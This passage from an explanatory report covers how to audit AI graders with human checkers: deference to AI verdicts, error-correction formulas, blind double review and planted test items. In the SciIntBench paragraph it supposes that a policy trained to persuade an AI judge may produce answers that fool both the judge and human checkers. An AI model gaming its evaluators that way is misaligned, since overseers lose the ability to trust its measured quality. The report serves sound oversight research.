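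Jain and colleagues got a better result by giving people only the cases on which the AI was unsure. They had an AI fact-checker judge each sentence 50 times and measured its confidence as the share of attempts that gave the most common verdict. On its own, the AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3%. Using the workers' verdicts for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

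Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the workers could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had found. When the assistant showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, people relied on it too much. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer may always defer to it. As the workers got better at the task with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate. These accuracy figures combine missed errors with false alarms, so they don't show which of the two the assistance changed.

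This method produces better labels but does not audit the AI. The published percentages imply that the fact-checker made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in the 1,638 sentences that no worker reviewed under this method. Measuring those errors would still take random checks.

### How checker errors distort an audit

Suppose a grader is wrong on 2% of items, and a checker who cannot see its verdicts makes random mistakes on 5%. In 1,000 items, the checker catches 19 of the grader's 20 errors but also disputes 49 of its 980 correct verdicts. The measured error rate is then 6.8% (68 items), more than three times the true rate. Suppose instead that the checker sees the grader's verdicts, accepts them without thinking on half the items, and makes no other mistakes. The checker then finds about 10 of the 20 errors, and the measured error rate is about 1%.

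Just to detect a fault, a checker who notices it half the time needs about twice as many checks. For a fault in 1% of items, that means 598 instead of 299, as calculated earlier. If two such checkers read the same items and their misses are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them notices the fault in an affected item. They then need only 398 items, but this takes 796 readings. Giving them different items is more efficient because it takes only 598 readings in total. Neither arrangement helps with a fault that all the checkers overlook.

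If a developer knows how often checkers make each kind of mistake, Choi and colleagues show how to correct the measured share of correct answers. Let r be the share of answers that people mark as correct, h the chance that they accept a correct answer, and f the chance that they accept a wrong one:

true share of correct answers = (r − f) ÷ (h − f)

This is the same correction as for an AI judge. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and checkers accept all of those and 30% of the 200 wrong ones. They mark 860 as correct, and the formula gives (0.86 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.80, the true share. The correction makes the estimate less precise. A margin of 2 points takes about 2,360 checks instead of 1,537, even if the developer knows h and f exactly. In practice, the developer has to estimate h and f from items that someone has carefully confirmed to be right or wrong, and extra audit checks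 cannot remove the uncertainty in those two estimates.

Measuring the grader's error rates requires a further assumption, that human and grader errors are independent given the truth. For wrong answers, this means that people are no more likely to accept one the grader accepted than one it rejected. Suppose the grader in this example accepts 80 of the 200 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 40%. The checkers recognise 140 of the 200 as wrong. If the errors are independent, the grader has accepted about 56 of those 140, which gives the right rate of 40%. But if the grader accepts all 60 wrong answers that the checkers miss, it has accepted only 20 of the 140, and the audit's estimate is 14%. The formula in Choi and colleagues also gives 14%, because the shared errors can't be detected from the labels.

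Human checkers' errors may not be independent of the AI grader's. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow the norms of research integrity, three people and two AI judges labelled about 1,000 responses. The people agreed least, both with each other and with the AI judges, on the prompts classed as covert. This suggests that people and AI judges found the same items difficult, though it doesn't prove they made the same mistakes. A policy trained to persuade an AI judge may also produce more answers that fool both the judge and the human checkers.

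### Blind double review

Blind review hides the grader's verdict from checkers so that they can't defer to it. In double review, two people also work without seeing each other's labels. For *Harness-Bench* (2026), two people reviewed 100 agent runs without seeing an AI model's error labels. They gave identical labels on 97 runs, and each agreed with the model on 97 or 98. However, they could see each run's final score, so the review was not completely blind.

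In one study in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), each item's name ended in a code for the correct answer, which the annotator could have used to label it. The annotator said they had not noticed the code, and later studies used meaningless names. In another of the paper's studies, an annotator judged 60 items under proper blinding but pressed the wrong key on three. Correcting those three labels raised the annotator's kappa with the automated grader from 0.791 to 0.900, so the slips had roughly doubled the disagreement. People usually look for slips where labels conflict, so a slip that agrees with the grader could easily go unnoticed.

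High agreement is weaker evidence of reliability when checkers can see the AI's label before judging. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for records of coding agents, and two people independently reviewed them. Kappa between the reviewers ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, but both started from the same draft and may have accepted the same mistakes. For *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), a check compared 272 items with the AI's recorded verdicts and confirmed 96% of the verdicts. That figure could reflect accurate verdicts, deference to the AI, or both. A developer could measure the effect of deference by hiding the verdicts from a random half of the checkers. If checkers approved 96% of the verdicts they could see, but only 90% of the hidden verdicts matched the checkers' own, showing the verdicts would account for about 6 percentage points of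 the agreement.

Double review can also give a rough estimate of the errors that both checkers missed. Suppose one checker finds 30 grading errors in a sample, the other finds 24, and 18 errors appear on both lists. The second checker found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%, so the second checker's 24 are probably about 60% of all the errors, which would make 40 in total. Together they found 36, so they missed about four. This estimate again depends on the checkers missing errors independently. If they tend to overlook the same errors, the true number missed is higher.

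### Expert adjudication and planted items

When two checkers disagree, an expert adjudicator can decide, as in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*. This takes little time because the adjudicator reads only the disputed items, but it misses errors that both checkers made. The expert who rejected 8 of 30 accepted agent runs found those errors by checking labels that nobody had disputed. An adjudicator should therefore also read a random sample of the items on which the checkers agreed.

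A developer can test the checkers directly by planting items with known grading errors in their normal workload and counting how many they catch, much as airport security services add images of weapons to luggage scans. If checkers catch 54 of 60 planted errors, their detection rate is about 90%, with a margin of about 8 points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes 139 planted errors. The developer should also plant correct verdicts that look suspicious, to measure false alarms, and spread all the planted items through the day, to see whether accuracy drops as checkers tire.

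There is little direct evidence for planted items in this kind of work. Wen and colleagues came close to using them when they trained evaluators on warm-up examples and checked their skill by their error rates on questions with known answers. Those evaluators still accepted up to 70% of the wrong answers after the model's training. A test on easy examples would have overestimated how well they could judge persuasive ones, so planted errors need to include recent, convincing outputs from the model being trained.
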